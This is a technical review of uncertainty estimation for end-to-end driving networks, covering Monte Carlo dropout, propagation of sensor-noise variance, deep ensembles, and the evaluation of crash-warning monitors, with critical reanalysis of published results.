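$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(T-1)}}$$

Recent work has used surprisingly few passes. Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, used five.

| Passes | Typical error of the standard deviation | Used by |
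|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | Marvi and colleagues, during training |
| 16 | 18% | Stocco and colleagues, on a small physical car |
| 20 | 16% | Chugh and Dorn, for motorway paths |
| 64 | 9% | Stocco and colleagues, in a simulator |
| 128 | 6% | Michelmore and colleagues, in a simulator |

Too few passes cause false alarms. Suppose the true standard deviation is 0.2 degrees and the alarm goes off when the estimate exceeds 0.3. With five passes, and the variance computed by dividing by T − 1, false alarms occur in about 6% of frames, or roughly every 1.7 seconds at ten frames a second. With 20 passes, the rate falls to about 0.1%. Averaging the variance over several frames would also reduce false alarms but would delay the warning.

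The passes are independent, so a graphics processor with enough memory can run them side by side. Gal and Ghahramani point out that this takes no longer than a single pass, and they got a reasonable estimate from ten passes. In practice, the hardware limits how many passes can run at once. Michelmore and colleagues ran 128 passes per image on a desktop computer and kept up with a simulator that sent about six frames a second. Their car drove at about 15 miles per hour and covered 1.1 metres between frames, which would rise to five metres at 30 metres per second.

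Stocco and colleagues drove a one-sixteenth-scale model car with little graphics memory. They reduced the number of passes from 64 in the simulator to 16 on the car, which let it process about 20 frames a second. Any comparison between the simulator and the car has to allow for the noisier estimates from 16 passes.

Brach, Sick and Dürr (2020), in *Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation*, avoid repeated passes by calculating the mean and variance layer by layer. If a unit has mean E and variance V before dropout, then with the usual rescaling its mean stays the same and its variance becomes

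$$V'=\frac{V+pE^2}{1-p}$$

A fully connected layer then multiplies each variance by the square of its weight and adds the results. V is zero for the original inputs, so this reduces to the formula for the single linear layer. For ReLU, the method treats the incoming values as normally distributed and uses a known formula for the part above zero.

They tested the method on nine small regression datasets, using a network with one hidden layer. It was about as accurate as 10,000 ordinary passes, and on the largest dataset it cut the running time from 31 seconds to 0.05 seconds. This comparison favors the method, since few driving systems would run 10,000 passes. If the time is proportional to the number of passes, 20 passes would have taken about 0.06 seconds.

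The method ignores correlations between units. Brach and colleagues argue that these are small in deeper layers because dropout reduces them. Their argument is harder to accept for convolutional layers, where neighbouring units share most of their inputs, and especially for spatial dropout, which switches neighbouring units off together. The method also gives only a mean and a variance, so a tester can't check whether the predictions form separate groups of left and right turns.

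Dropout can also make the driving itself worse. Marvi and colleagues trained policies in a simulator by self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the vehicles. These policies receive positions and road geometry instead of camera images, and choose among 91 combinations of acceleration and steering. During training, half the vehicles earned a reward for raising the uncertainty of their neighbours, which forced the other half to practise in confusing traffic. The uncertainty was the mutual information of the actions plus the standard deviation of the policy's estimate of future reward. (These two quantities have different units, so the scale of the rewards affects how much each one counts.)

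The ordinary policy reached its goal without a collision 99.29% of the time. Adding dropout at a rate of 0.2 without the new reward lowered this to 98.50%, roughly doubling the share of failures. With both dropout and the new reward, the success rate was 99.41%. Michelmore and colleagues found that dropout improved steering on recorded images, where averaging 128 passes gave an error of 0.111, compared with 0.121 for one pass without dropout. A tester who adds dropout to a policy should therefore repeat the driving tests on the new version, with the steering calculated as it will be on the car.

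## Combining known sensor noise with dropout

Monte Carlo dropout runs one image through many versions of a network, so the spread of its predictions leaves out the effect of noise in the image. Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza (2020), in *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, calculate that effect from the camera's known noise variance and add it to the dropout variance. Their method works on an already trained network, which makes it attractive for testing a finished driving policy, but many real camera faults violate its assumptions about the noise.

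### Why dropout misses sensor noise

In the single linear layer used earlier, with inputs x_i and weights w_i, independent input noise of variance v_i adds a second output variance to the one from dropout:

$$V_{\text{dropout}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i (w_i x_i)^2, \qquad V_{\text{noise}}=\sum_i w_i^2 v_i$$

The pixel values appear only in the dropout variance, and the noise level appears only in the noise variance. A pixel with the value zero, which is mid-grey in many steering networks, adds nothing to the dropout variance, but noise in that pixel still changes the steering as much as noise in any other pixel with the same weight. Quadrupling the camera's noise variance would quadruple V_noise and leave V_dropout almost unchanged.

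In a deep network, a noisy image can still raise the dropout spread, because it may be unlike the training images. But the size of this rise need not correspond to the steering error that the noise causes. The constant that Gal and Ghahramani add for data noise doesn't fix this, since it is the same for every image. Loquercio and colleagues object that noise levels differ between images, and that a hand-tuned constant doesn't use what the tester knows about the sensor.

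### Carrying a mean and a variance through each layer

The calculation is called assumed density filtering. Gast and Roth (2018), in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, adapted it to deep convolutional networks, using formulas that Frey and Hinton published in 1999. The method represents every value in the network as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v. At the input, the mean is the recorded pixel value and the variance is the sensor's noise variance. After each layer, the distributions may no longer be normal, so the method replaces each one with a normal distribution of the same mean and variance (the "assumed density") before the next layer.

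For a linear layer with weights W_ji and constants b_j, which includes convolutions, the rules are

$$\mu'_j=\sum_i W_{ji}\,\mu_i+b_j, \qquad v'_j=\sum_i W_{ji}^2\,v_i$$

For a ReLU unit whose input has mean μ and standard deviation σ, they are

$$\mu'=\mu\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)+\sigma\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

$$v'=(\mu^2+\sigma^2)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)+\mu\sigma\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)-\mu'^2$$

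Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The variance formula in Gast and Roth has μ where it should have μ². For an input with mean 2 and variance 1, the misprinted formula gives an impossible output variance of -0.99. The correct value is 0.96.

Suppose two pixels have values 0.5 and 0.3, each with a noise variance of 0.01, and a unit has weights 2 and -3 and a constant of 0.1. Before the ReLU, the mean is 0.2 and the variance is 4 × 0.01 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.13. After the ReLU, the mean is 0.27 and the variance is 0.075. Without noise, the unit would output 0.2. The mean is higher with noise because the ReLU sets to zero the negative values that noise sometimes produces. The steering angle from this calculation can therefore differ slightly from the network's ordinary output.

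If the mean before the ReLU were -0.2, this unit would output zero in the ordinary network on every dropout pass that didn't change its inputs. Assumed density filtering gives the unit a mean output of 0.07 and a variance of 0.02, because noise sometimes pushes the value before the ReLU above zero. The method can therefore account for units that are close to activating, which dropout may not do.

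Max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, has an exact solution for two inputs. Gast and Roth apply it repeatedly for larger groups. They also add 0.0001 to every variance in every layer to keep the arithmetic stable. A tester should check whether the software does this, because the constant can be larger than the variance of the camera noise. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a noise standard deviation of 2 grey levels out of 255 is a variance of only 0.00006.

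### Adding the dropout part

Gast and Roth make one pass and leave model uncertainty out. Loquercio and colleagues repeat the pass T times with dropout on, which gives a mean μ_t and a variance v_t for each pass. The total variance is

$$V_{\text{total}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}v_t+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mu_t-\bar\mu)^2$$

where μ̄ is the average of the means. The average of the v_t is the data part, and the spread of the μ_t is the model part.

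Suppose three passes give steering means of 2.0, 2.4 and 1.9 degrees, with variances of 0.05, 0.07 and 0.06 square degrees. The data part is the average of the variances, 0.060. The steering means average 2.1 degrees, and their squared differences from that average are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.04, so the model part is 0.14/3 = 0.047. The total variance is 0.107, which gives a standard deviation of 0.33 degrees, compared with 0.22 degrees from the model part alone.

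Loquercio and colleagues argue that sensor noise should also raise the model part, because a network's predictions should be less certain when its training data contained no such noise. In their method, noise can affect the model part only by changing the means μ_t. Linear layers calculate the mean without using the variance, so any effect must come from the ReLU units and any pooling. When a ReLU unit's input mean is twice its standard deviation, noise shifts the unit's mean output by only 0.4%. Small noise therefore has little effect on the model part, and this effect does not depend on how much noise the training data contained.

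Dropout also inflates the data part. The usual rescaling multiplies each surviving value by 1/(1 − p) and its variance by the square of that. Since only a fraction 1 − p of the values survive, the variance grows on average by a factor of 1/(1 − p) in each layer with dropout. With a dropout rate p of 0.05 in eight layers, and ignoring the ReLU units, the data part is about 50% too large. This matters if a tester wants to report how much of the uncertainty comes from the camera.

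Each pass takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one, because every linear layer runs once for the means and again, with squared weights, for the variances. A desktop graphics card processed about ten images a second with 20 passes per image. A tester who needs only the total uncertainty could use the single-pass method of Brach and colleagues, which also propagates means and variances, and set its input variance to the sensor's noise variance instead of zero.

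### Choosing a dropout rate after training

A network trained without dropout has no dropout rate to reuse. Loquercio and colleagues insert dropout layers into the finished network and try 20 rates between 0 and 1, spaced on a logarithmic scale. They keep the rate with the lowest negative log-likelihood, summed over labelled images:

$$\frac{1}{2}\ln V_{\text{total}}+\frac{(y-\bar\mu)^2}{2V_{\text{total}}}$$

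The score is lowest when the variance equals the squared error. For a steering error of 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.1 scores -1.80. Doubling the standard deviation to 0.2 gives -1.48 and halving it to 0.05 gives -1.00, so the score penalizes overconfidence more than excessive caution.

They justify the search with a proof that the best-scoring dropout rate also brings the dropout distribution closest to the true distribution of the weights. The proof assumes normally distributed outputs and a trained network that is already very accurate. It also doesn't restore the link between dropout training and Bayesian inference, because the network wasn't trained with dropout.

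The search can also count ambiguity in the data as model uncertainty. If some drivers in the labelled data turn left at a fork and others turn right, the errors there are large, and a higher dropout rate will improve the score. And because the search fits the rate to the labelled images, the rate may be wrong for images unlike them, which are the ones a robustness test is meant to cover.

### Learning the data variance instead

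Kendall and Gal's second network output, which predicts a variance for each image, also measures data uncertainty. The network predicts the logarithm of the variance to prevent division by zero. When this output is combined with dropout, the total has the same form as above, with the predicted variance in place of v_t. Adding the output changes the network and its training loss, so an existing policy has to be retrained.

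The data variance from assumed density filtering covers only the sensor noise that the tester specifies, so it is zero for a noise-free image of a fork in the road. A learned data variance can include anything that made the training labels hard to predict. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) links uncertainty about speed to traffic lights and the unpredictable movements of other road users, and uncertainty about sideways movement to noise in the training labels, none of which comes from the camera.

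A learned variance, however, may not respond to noise that was absent from the training images, whereas a calculated variance rises when the tester enters a higher noise level. Kendall and Gal trained a network to estimate distances using the Make3D dataset, then tested it on indoor scenes from another dataset. The model variance rose from 2.78 to 4.87, while the learned data variance fell slightly, from 0.485 to 0.461. With a quarter of the training data, the model variance rose from 7.73 to 15.0 and the data variance fell from 0.506 to 0.388.

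A variance can be learned without retraining the policy. *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025) trains a separate estimator that receives the image and the trained network's output. The average uncertainty it estimated rose over seven levels of Gaussian noise, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.5 on pixel values between 0 and 1. It still rose, though slightly less, when the estimator received the noisy image with the output for the clean one, so the estimator was responding to the image as well as to changes in the output.

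### The steering results of 2020

Loquercio and colleagues tested their method on DroNet, a small steering network used for flying drones. They ran the test open-loop on the Udacity dataset, which has about 70,000 images from a real car, in five recordings for training and one for testing. They assumed sensor noise of 2 grey levels, which they call typical for this kind of camera, and used 20 passes for every method that needs sampling.

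| Method | Retraining | Root mean squared error | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | Best score with one fixed variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout alone | Yes | 0.09 | -0.72 | -0.99 |
| Assumed density filtering alone | Yes | 0.10 | -0.89 | -0.88 |
| Learned variance | Yes | 0.11 | -1.1 | -0.79 |
| Assumed density filtering with dropout | No | 0.09 | -1.0 | -0.99 |

The combined method matched the steering error of dropout alone and had a much better likelihood score. The learned variance had the best likelihood score but steered less accurately. (This loss of accuracy is not inevitable, since Kendall and Gal found that a learned variance slightly improved the labelling of street scenes.)

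The last column is a check that is not in the paper. It shows the score a tester would get by ignoring the images and giving every frame the same variance. The best choice of variance is the mean squared error E², which gives a score of ln E + 1/2, plus a constant of 0.92 that many programs include. With that constant, an E of 0.09 gives -0.99, practically the same as the combined method's -1.0. Rounding in the published errors can change these values by about 0.05.

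On this reading, only the learned variance clearly beats a fixed one. The formula printed in the paper omits the constant, in which case the fixed variance would score -1.91 and beat all four methods. Either way, the -1.0 shows that the variances are about the right size on average, but it is not evidence that they are larger on frames where the steering is worse.

Part of the improvement over dropout alone may also come from searching for the dropout rate that minimizes the score reported in the table. A fairer comparison would tune the rate for dropout alone in the same way.

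The gain of up to 23% claimed in the abstract comes from a different task, predicting how objects in a video will move, where the log-likelihood score improved from 5.28 to 4.07. A percentage change in log-likelihood has little meaning because it depends on the units used to measure the motion.

The paper's only closed-loop test used a simulated quadrotor. A small network corrected the flight controller for effects such as air drag, and the software ignored the correction whenever the total uncertainty exceeded five times its usual average. This reduced tracking error from 0.255 to 0.234 on a figure-of-eight path and from 0.086 to 0.084 on a circle. The network's inputs were measurements of the vehicle's motion, so the test provides little evidence about camera noise.

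### What happens when the noise estimate is wrong

Loquercio and colleagues tested how much the noise estimate matters by adding Gaussian noise of known variance to the steering images while keeping the method's assumed variance at 0.01. This table gives log-likelihoods, so higher is better.

| Method | True variance 0.01 | True variance 0.05 | True variance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout alone | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
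| Assumed density filtering alone | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Learned variance | 0.99 | 0.30 | -0.11 |
| Assumed density filtering with dropout | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

They conclude that the method is robust to wrong noise estimates and copes better with rising noise than the alternatives. The table only partly supports this. The combined method scores best at a variance of 0.1, but at 0.05 dropout alone and assumed density filtering alone both score higher. Between the lowest and highest noise levels, the combined method's score falls by 0.84, more than the 0.64 for dropout alone and the 0.70 for assumed density filtering alone. The differences at 0.05 are small, and the table includes no repeated runs or error ranges.

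The experiment also doesn't show whether scores fall because the noise estimate is wrong or because the images are harder. Dropout alone uses no noise estimate, yet it also loses most of its score, presumably because the network steers worse on noisier images. Separating the two effects would require runs in which the method assumes the true variance, at both 0.05 and 0.1. If those runs scored much higher than 0.30 and 0.11, the wrong estimate would be to blame. If they scored about the same, the assumed variance would hardly matter, which would weaken the case for a method built around it.

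A rough calculation suggests that a wrong estimate of the noise variance can change the total uncertainty substantially. When the noise is small, the data part is proportional to the assumed variance. In the example with three passes, if the true noise variance were ten times the assumed one, the data part would rise from 0.060 to about 0.60 and the total from 0.107 to about 0.65. The reported standard deviation should then have been 0.80 degrees instead of 0.33.

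### Gaussian noise, independent units and a known variance

Gaussian noise is probably the least harmful of the method's assumptions. *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models* (2025) treats the network as linear around the given input and derives the output variance for uniform noise between −β and β. The result is the noise variance, β²/3, times the squared length of the gradient, which is the same rule as for Gaussian noise. So for small disturbances, the output variance depends on the variance of the noise and not on the shape of its distribution. Rare extreme values still matter if they are large enough to switch units on or off.

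Treating the units in a layer as independent can cause much larger errors. Suppose two units copy the same noisy pixel, whose variance is v. The true variance is zero if the next layer subtracts one from the other, because the noise cancels, and 4v if it adds them. Assumed density filtering gives 2v in both cases. If the layer adds 100 copies, the method understates the variance by a factor of 100. As with the method of Brach and colleagues, such errors are likely in convolutional layers and can go in either direction.

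*An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (Wright, Nakahira and Moura, 2024) removes this assumption by also tracking how each pair of units varies together. On small networks with random weights, the variance measured from 75,000 random noise samples was on average 0.7% to 1.6% larger than the calculated variance. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of units, so PilotNet's 39,600 input values alone would need a table of about 1.6 billion entries, or 6 gigabytes.

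Another check takes less computation, needing only one backward pass through the network. For small noise, the output variance is the sum of g_i²v_i, where g_i is the gradient of the steering output with respect to pixel i. This sum accounts for all the shared inputs. If it differs greatly from the data part of a single pass without dropout, the independence assumption is a likely cause.

The noise variance is easiest to know for raw images from a calibrated camera. The rules accept a separate variance for each pixel, so a tester can enter the brightness-dependent formula ax + b instead of a single value such as 2 grey levels. In processed images, the variance also depends on the camera's processing. For example, brightening a night picture eightfold multiplies the noise variance by 64. Liu, Ok and colleagues train a network to predict the noise of each measurement from the raw sensor data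 in *Deep Inference for Covariance Estimation*. These predictions can replace the fixed value, but training the network requires examples in which the true measurement error is known.

### Faults that a noise variance cannot represent

The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists measurement noise, limited range, calibration errors and low resolution as sensor-related sources of data uncertainty. Of these, only measurement noise can naturally be modeled as an independent variance for each pixel. A badly aligned camera, for example, shifts the whole picture the same way in every frame. Many of the faults that a robustness test should include are similarly hard to represent with independent variances.

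| Fault | What happens to the calculated data variance |
|---|---|
| Row stripes | It treats a shared error as independent, and can understate the standard deviation by a factor of up to about 24 |
| Glare | It misses the shift in brightness that many pixels share |
| Blur | It stays about the same, although detail has disappeared |
| Mud on the lens | It treats the colour of the mud as a good measurement of the road |
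| Clipped highlights | The noise there is close to zero, so an accurate noise model lowers it |
| Black image | Only read-out noise remains, so the input variance is at its lowest when there is nothing to see |
| Frozen image | It repeats the value for the old frame |

The clipped and black images are the most worrying, because a more accurate noise model makes the answer worse on them. A monitor based on this method needs separate checks for these images.

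Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, train a driving network to recognize damaged camera and lidar data. Their software adds one of eight camera faults or five lidar faults to clean data and records how badly the fault damages each pixel, from 0 (untouched) to 1 (destroyed). The network learns to predict a variance that rises with the damage, and uses it to reduce the influence of damaged regions. They argue that learning the variance from prediction errors alone would be unstable, because a badly damaged image may not contain enough information to learn from.

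Tao and colleagues' list of sensor failures includes mud, flare and blackouts, which a noise variance can't represent, but they acknowledge that the list is not a complete model of real failures. The evaluation used routes and fault severities held out from training, which is a weaker test than using kinds of fault absent from training.

### Lidar and larger driving models

Lidar was an early application of the combined method. *SalsaNext* (2020) labels each point in a lidar scan as road, car and so on. It estimates data uncertainty with assumed density filtering, using the input noise from the sensor's data sheet, and model uncertainty with dropout. According to *Invascal* (2026), which estimates uncertainty in a single pass, lidar research has moved towards methods that don't need sampling because of the computation it requires.

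Most driving papers from 2025 and 2026 seem to learn the data variance instead of calculating it from sensor noise. *SUPER-AD* (Ryu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) estimates it on a top-down map of the road, which its camera-only planner then uses. Chugh and Dorn carry a variance through part of their motorway predictor, but it is a learned variance of the vehicle's motion. The equations that turn motion into position are not linear, so they draw samples using this variance and pass each one through the equations.

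Assumed density filtering is hard to use on larger models partly because many of them are transformers, which use attention to set how much each part of the input influences the others. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the rule for linear layers doesn't apply to attention, because attention multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) compares two approximations. The first treats the attention weights as exact and is much faster. The second includes their variance, which is more realistic but can make the calculated variances grow quickly from layer to layer.

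A tester can avoid these rules by sampling the sensor noise too. For each dropout selection, the software makes two copies of the image, adds a separate noise sample to each, and runs the network on both with the same units switched off. Half the average squared difference between the paired outputs estimates the data part. With 20 selections this takes 40 ordinary passes, about the same computation as 20 passes of assumed density filtering. The estimate is rougher, but it doesn't assume the units are independent, and the noise samples can include stripes, blotches or anything else the tester can simulate.

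## Checking whether uncertainty predicts errors and crashes

An uncertainty score works as a warning only if it is higher before failures than during safe driving. Dropout doesn't guarantee this, so a tester has to compare the scores with actual failures. In published tests on steering networks, dropout gave some warning but also many false alarms. Groups of separately trained networks did considerably better.

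### How to run the check

1. Define failure, for example leaving the road, and label every failure in the test drives.
2. Fix a time window before each failure, and leave out the frames after the failure begins.
3. Record the uncertainty during normal driving, and set an alarm threshold that it rarely exceeds.
4. On separate drives, report the share of failures detected, the false alarm rate and the warning time.

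Grewal and colleagues set the threshold in step 3 using the highest score in each one-second window of normal driving. They fit a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to these maxima. A threshold at the 99% point of the curve should produce a false alarm in 1% of safe windows, or about every 100 seconds. The interval increases to about 17 minutes at 99.9% and about 28 hours at 99.999%. A few laps of normal driving are too short to confirm the 28-hour figure, which depends almost entirely on the shape of the fitted curve.

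Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the separate data in step 4 must consist of whole drives or scenes. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) kept related frames together this way and chose every threshold before looking at the validation data.

### The ROC curve and the F3 score

Lowering the threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe frame has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

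Suppose two unsafe frames score 0.9 and 0.4, and three safe frames score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first unsafe frame scores higher than all three safe frames, and the second scores higher than two of them. The unsafe frame scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the area under the ROC curve is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The F3 score describes a single threshold. It combines recall R, the share of failures detected, with precision P, the share of alarms that are correct:

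$$F_3=\frac{10\,P\,R}{9\,P+R}$$

The F3 score gives recall far more weight than precision. A monitor with 100% recall and 50% precision scores 0.91, while one with 50% recall and 100% precision scores 0.53. This weighting is suitable when a missed crash is much worse than a false alarm, but it also gives a high score to a monitor that always sounds the alarm. If a quarter of the test windows precede a failure, that monitor has 100% recall, 25% precision and an F3 score of 0.77. A tester should report this baseline F3 score next to the score of the monitor being tested.

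### The Oxford study of 2018

Michelmore and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether uncertainty is higher when the predicted steering angle is wrong and before a crash. They trained a regression network and a classifier on 24,496 images from the Udacity simulator, setting aside a random 20% for testing.

For the steering test, the researchers picked 200 test images at random and drew a straight line on each from the car at the predicted angle, representing roughly three seconds of travel. A person labelled the angle safe if the line ended on the road and unsafe if it didn't.

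The regression network's variance separated safe from unsafe steering angles with an area under the curve of 0.64. Mutual information had an area of 0.77, the highest of the classifier's three uncertainty scores. Michelmore and colleagues set a threshold of 0.612 on mutual information, which caught 81% of the unsafe angles but also flagged 28% of the safe ones.

The difference between 0.64 and 0.77 is less certain than it looks. The paper doesn't give the number of unsafe images, but if there were 40, each area would have a margin of error of about 0.1 and the two ranges would overlap. The networks also made different predictions, so their labels may have differed too.

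The straight line is a questionable test in bends. At 15 miles per hour, a car travels about 20 metres in three seconds. In a bend with a radius of 30 metres, a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres needs a steering angle of about 5 degrees. A straight line at that angle ends about 4.6 metres from the middle of the road, so a person could label good steering as unsafe. Amini and colleagues found that dropout variance rises in tight bends, so part of the area of 0.77 may come from detecting bends instead of errors.

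The crash test avoids this problem because the simulator determines what happens. Michelmore and colleagues let the networks drive until they crashed. The classifier crashed at most about once per lap on average. They compared mutual information a few seconds before each crash with values from normal driving. The results were best three seconds before a crash, when a mutual information threshold of 0.501 detected 73% of the crashes with a false alarm rate of 28%.

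For the first five crashes, they also list when the score first passed the threshold and when it reached its clearest peak:

| Crash | First above the threshold | Clearest peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 s before | 3.0 s before |
| 2 | 7.5 s before | 5.2 s before |
| 3 | 7.0 s before | 2.7 s before |
| 4 | 6.5 s before | 1.2 s before |
| 5 | 6.7 s before | 4.5 s before |

These warning times are hard to interpret. With six frames a second and a 28% false alarm rate, the score would often pass the threshold within a few seconds even if no crash were coming. The peaks are more informative, but nobody can identify a peak until the score has fallen.

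Michelmore and colleagues don't report the total number of crashes. Their 73% detection rate could mean 8 out of 11, in which case the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 94%. They also don't describe separate data for testing the thresholds. Choosing the best threshold and warning time on the same crashes used for the final score makes the result look better than it would on new crashes. They call the crash results preliminary.

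### What 28% false alarms mean in use

Suppose 1% of frames are unsafe and a monitor has the rates from the steering test, 81% detection and 28% false alarms. Out of 10,000 frames:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 81 | 19 | 100 |
| Safe | 2,772 | 7,128 | 9,900 |
| All | 2,853 | 7,147 | 10,000 |

Only 81 of the 2,853 flagged frames (2.8%) are unsafe. For half the flagged frames to be unsafe at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 28% to about 0.8%. Of the frames without an alarm, 0.27% are unsafe, compared with 1% of all frames. The score therefore helps distinguish safe frames from unsafe ones, but not well enough for an alarm that a driver would take seriously.

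Failures on real roads are much rarer. If a car has one failure in 10,000 seconds of driving (a little under three hours), a monitor that detects 92% of failures and flags 1% of safe one-second windows will produce about 100 false alarms per failure. Precision measured on a test set full of crashes therefore doesn't carry over to the road, though the detection and false alarm rates carry over better if driving conditions are similar.

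### Adding the change over time

A single frame shows how far the dropout passes disagree, but not whether the output has just changed abruptly. Cui, Isele and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning*, combined both in one score for each control signal:

$$U=\left(D\,H\,V+\lambda S\right)^2$$

They ran 20 passes per image and sorted the outputs into bins. H is the entropy of the binned outputs, V is the variation ratio, and S is the average distance from the most common output. D measures change over time as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the current outputs and those of the previous frame. The constant λ brings the two parts to a similar size.

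Cui and colleagues used an existing CARLA network that controls steering and throttle and also receives a route command, such as "turn left". They ran it in a town that was not in its training data, mostly on routes where it drove badly. Infractions were collisions, driving onto the kerb and crossing into the opposite lane. They counted an alarm as correct if an infraction followed within 3, 5 or 10 frames, which is about 1, 1.7 or 3.3 seconds. The combined score predicted infractions better than S alone for either steering or throttle, as measured by the area under the ROC curve.

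The formula can miss a sudden change when every pass gives the same output. If all 20 passes predict left in one frame and right in the next, D is large but H and V are zero, so the product is zero, and so is S. A tester can catch such jumps by adding D as a separate term.

The route command affected uncertainty more than unfamiliar surroundings did. Median uncertainty was 0.788 in the training town and 0.820 in the new one, a rise of 4%. Within the training town, it was about 21% higher for right turns than for following the road. With a single threshold, many alarms would go off just because the car was turning right, so Cui and colleagues recommend a different threshold for each command.

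### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a group of networks, usually with the same design, trained separately on the same data. Each starts from different random weights and sees the training images in a different order. Every network then processes each new image. The mean of their outputs is the steering angle, and the variance is the uncertainty. The networks tend to disagree on unfamiliar images because training pushes them towards the same answer only on familiar ones.

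Dropout passes, by contrast, all use variations of one trained network. If that network has learned to steer by a line of trees, nearly every pass at a low dropout rate will do the same. Separately trained networks may rely on different features, in which case they will disagree when one disappears.

Dropout also makes predictions vary on images the network has learned well, as in the earlier example with a single weight. Several single-weight networks trained without dropout would all learn the same weight, so the spread of their predictions would be zero. An ensemble's uncertainty is therefore lower during normal driving, so its alarm threshold can be lower too.

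### Dropout and ensembles on 265 failures

Grewal and colleagues compared the two methods on more than 70 simulated drives from earlier studies. The drives, which contain 265 failures, fall into three groups. The extreme weather group has 21 laps that combine darkness, rain, snow and fog, with large changes in brightness. The moderate group has 30 laps with milder rain, fog or snow. The last group has sunny weather but defective driving networks, which researchers produced by deliberately introducing training faults.

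They tried seven dropout rates from 0.05 to 0.35, and tested each rate with nine different numbers of passes, from 2 to 128. Networks with dropout rates above 0.40 couldn't finish a lap. For the ensembles, they trained 138 networks and combined them into 30 groups of 2 to 120 networks each. All the training images showed sunny weather.

The comparison also included two existing monitors, SelfOracle and ThirdEye. SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it. Because it learned only from sunny images, a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar scene. ThirdEye calculates attention maps, which show which parts of the image influence the steering, and raises an alarm when these maps change unusually.

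The table gives recall followed by precision, in percent, averaged over warning times of one, two and three seconds. The last column is the F3 score over all three groups, multiplied by 100.

| Monitor | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Defective networks | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 96 / 22 | 83 / 26 | 95 / 63 | 76 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100 / 42 | 89 / 91 | 92 / 100 | 90 |
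| Ensemble of 10 | 100 / 42 | 92 / 96 | 95 / 100 | 92 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 / 100 | 90 / 91 | 93 / 98 | 94 |
| SelfOracle | 95 / 72 | 84 / 44 | 57 / 65 | 75 |
| ThirdEye | 94 / 19 | 75 / 12 | 95 / 43 | 66 |

Dropout found nearly as many failures as the ensembles, but about three quarters of its alarms in bad weather were false. More passes made little difference, with an F3 score of 73 at 64 passes and 74 at 128. A dropout rate of 0.05 worked best. The difference between dropout and SelfOracle was not statistically significant, but the ensembles were significantly better than both existing monitors.

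The abstract's claim that deep ensembles detected most failures "without any false alarms" is true of only some combinations in the table. In extreme weather, the ensembles of 5 and 10 models had a precision of 42%.

Earlier warnings are harder to give. These are the average detection rates over the three groups:

| Monitor | 1 second before | 2 seconds before | 3 seconds before |
|---|---|---|---|
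| Dropout, 32 passes | 98% | 95% | 83% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 97% | 84% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 99% | 84% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% |

Most of the decline comes from moderate weather, where dropout detected 63% of failures three seconds ahead and the ensemble of 50 detected 70%. In extreme weather, every ensemble in the table still detected all failures three seconds ahead. This is probably because the images are unfamiliar for the whole lap, which keeps the uncertainty high and the alarm on throughout, including three seconds before each crash.

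How good such an alarm is depends partly on where the tester counts false alarms. In describing their metrics, Grewal and colleagues write that they counted false alarms on normal sunny drives, but in their results they write that they measured precision in anomalous conditions. The largest ensemble's 100% precision is impressive if they counted false alarms on safe windows in the snow, but if they counted them only on sunny drives, a monitor that just recognized snow could get a perfect score. A tester should report the false alarm rate in both conditions.

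The recordings of defective networks failing already existed, but Grewal and colleagues trained new networks to measure the uncertainty and kept only those that drove several laps without failing. So the network that left the road was apparently not the one whose uncertainty they measured. The healthy networks' uncertainty rose on the views that a badly steered car produced, but a defective network's uncertainty may not rise when it makes mistakes. SelfOracle missed 43% of these failures, presumably because images of a sunny road are familiar input whichever network is steering.

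All the scores are probably somewhat optimistic, since Grewal and colleagues selected the best configurations and thresholds on the same failures they used for scoring. This helps methods with many configurations most, but the ensembles' lead is so large that selection alone probably doesn't explain it. Grewal and colleagues attribute the lead to ensembles capturing more sources of uncertainty, but they did not test this explanation.

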